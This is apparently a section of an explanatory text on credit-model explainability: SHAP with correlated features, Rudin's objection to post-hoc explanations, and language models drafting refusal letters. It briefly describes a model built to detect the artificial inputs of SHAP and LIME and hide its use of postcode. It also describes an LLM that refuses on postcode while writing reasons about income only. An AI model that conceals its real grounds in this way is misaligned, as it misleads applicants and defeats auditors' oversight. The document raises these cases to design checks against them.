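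When the bank tests explanations of an ensemble, agreement with the logistic regression's weights is no evidence that the explanations are faithful to the ensemble, because the regression is a different model. The reasons given for a decision have to match the model that made it.

### Correlated features

SHAP has to fill in values for the features it leaves out, commonly in one of two ways. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains that one method draws the missing values from a reference group, regardless of the known values, while the other averages only over people who share the known values. The two methods give the same answer only if the features are independent.

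Suppose half of the bank's applicants live in the north and half in the south, and that 80% of the northern applicants and 20% of the southern ones have a regular income. The model ignores postcode and predicts a risk of 10% for people with a regular income and 30% for people without, so the average prediction is 20%. For an applicant from the south without a regular income, the model predicts a risk of 30%, ten points above average.

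- *Drawing regardless of the known details:* postcode alone leaves the prediction at 20%, so it gets 0 points and income gets all 10.
- *Averaging over similar people:* the average risk in the south is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 26%. Postcode adds 6 points if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so it gets 3 points. Income gets the other 7.

The second method attributes part of the refusal to postcode, although the model never uses it. The bank should use the first method for refusal letters, because it has to give the factors it actually considered. But the first method can run the model on combinations of inputs that no real applicant could have, and a flexible model may give odd results for them. The second method may still interest the auditors, since it shows that other inputs carry information about where people live.

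Pratama and Tseng's ensemble shows the problem in real data. A past default had one of the largest weights in their logistic regression but ranked sixteenth of 17 features in the ensemble, which relied instead on the loan grade, a rating that already reflects the applicant's credit history. Reasons based on SHAP would therefore hardly ever mention a past default. They could describe the model accurately and still mislead an applicant whose default caused her bad grade. Switching to another explanation tool wouldn't help much. The bank would have to explain the grade as well, or replace it in the model with its components.

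### Can an unfaithful explanation be good enough?

Rudin argues that explaining black boxes, instead of building readable models, is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause great harm. A central objection is that the explanation may not match what the model does. Suppose a bank refuses 10,000 people a year and explains its ensemble's decisions with a simplified copy that agrees with the ensemble on 95% of those refusals. The other 500 people will get reasons taken from a copy that would have approved them. A small logistic regression avoids this because the bank can take its reasons from the same weights that produced the decision.

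The objection is stronger if the developer is dishonest. Pratama and Tseng note that an adversary can fool both SHAP and LIME, because the tools run the model on artificial inputs. A developer could build a model that uses postcode for real applicants but ignores it when it recognises an artificial input. The risk is small for a bank that trains its own model, and more serious for auditors who receive a vendor's model and can't see inside it.

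The objection is weaker when the bank can check an explanation by rerunning the model, however the model works inside. It can do this with the statement that lower utilisation would have led to approval. Sokol and Flach add that these explanations should give people something they can act on. It is useful to tell an applicant to pay off one of her loans, but not that she would have passed at a different age. They also warn against reading these statements as causal. The statement about utilisation describes the model's decision, and doesn't show that lower utilisation would make her more likely to repay.

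Even a true counterfactual can be bad advice. An applicant who pays off a loan might use up her savings, which the model also uses, and the bank may have retrained the model by the time she applies again. These problems affect a logistic regression just as much.

The objection is a good reason to prefer a readable model when people need to know how the whole model works, or when nobody can test the explanations. It is a weaker reason when the requirement concerns particular outputs that the bank can test. Rudin would probably reply that a readable model is often just as accurate, so there is no need to take the risk. Whether that is true for the bank depends on the accuracy gap in its own data.

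### Reasons written by a language model

A bank might ask a language model to turn SHAP values into a readable letter. Pratama and Tseng tried this with a small model that is far behind current ones, and examined in detail the case of an applicant who earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The text listed her age, income and plans for the venture as raising her risk, although the SHAP values showed all three lowering it. It also left out the size of the loan, by far the largest factor. One case can't show how often this happens, but the researchers suggest three automatic checks that would have caught these errors: the text must name only factors from the list it was given, state correctly whether each raises or lowers risk, and include the largest one. If a letter fails, the bank can send a fixed template instead.

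If the language model makes the decision itself, there may be no list to check against. Its written reasoning looks like an explanation but can omit what drove the output. For example, it could refuse an applicant because of her postcode and write only about her income. A requirement to "state reasons" is too weak, since any fluent text would meet it. The bank could instead require that changing a stated reason in the application changes the decision in a set share of test cases, and that changing an unstated factor, such as postcode, does not change it.

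### What this means for the lender's three requirements

**E1, refused applicants.** A post-hoc tool could meet this requirement for an ensemble or a neural network if its letters pass both the fidelity criterion and the fifty-reader test. TreeSHAP is a sensible first choice for a boosted ensemble because it gives the same values every time. With KernelSHAP or LIME, the bank should also run the tool twice on each application and check that it returns the same three factors. If the letter must include a change that would have led to approval, a counterfactual search can find one for any model. The bank's lawyers should judge whether the result satisfies Regulation B.

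**E2, loan officers.** A tool can produce the display, but no computed property shows whether it will help officers catch more typing errors. A chart could have perfect fidelity and still distract them, as visible weights did in the apartment experiments. The bank can only find out by running the officers' test, which it would also need to do for a display of a logistic regression's weights.

**E3, auditors.** A very simple tool can meet the requirement as drafted. The bank reruns the model with 50 other postcodes for each of 10,000 past applicants and reports how many decisions change. This takes 500,000 runs and works for any model. A SHAP report that averages over similar people would be a worse choice, because it could show a postcode effect in all ten of the testers' versions, including the five that have none.

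Neither report would settle the auditors' wider worry about stand-ins for ethnicity. For that, they need to compare the model's decisions with data on applicants' ethnicity, or a good estimate of it. Checking 10,000 past applicants also can't prove that postcode would never change the decision for any possible applicant. For that proof, the bank would need a tree or scorecard small enough to check completely, or a verification tool that can check a larger model completely.
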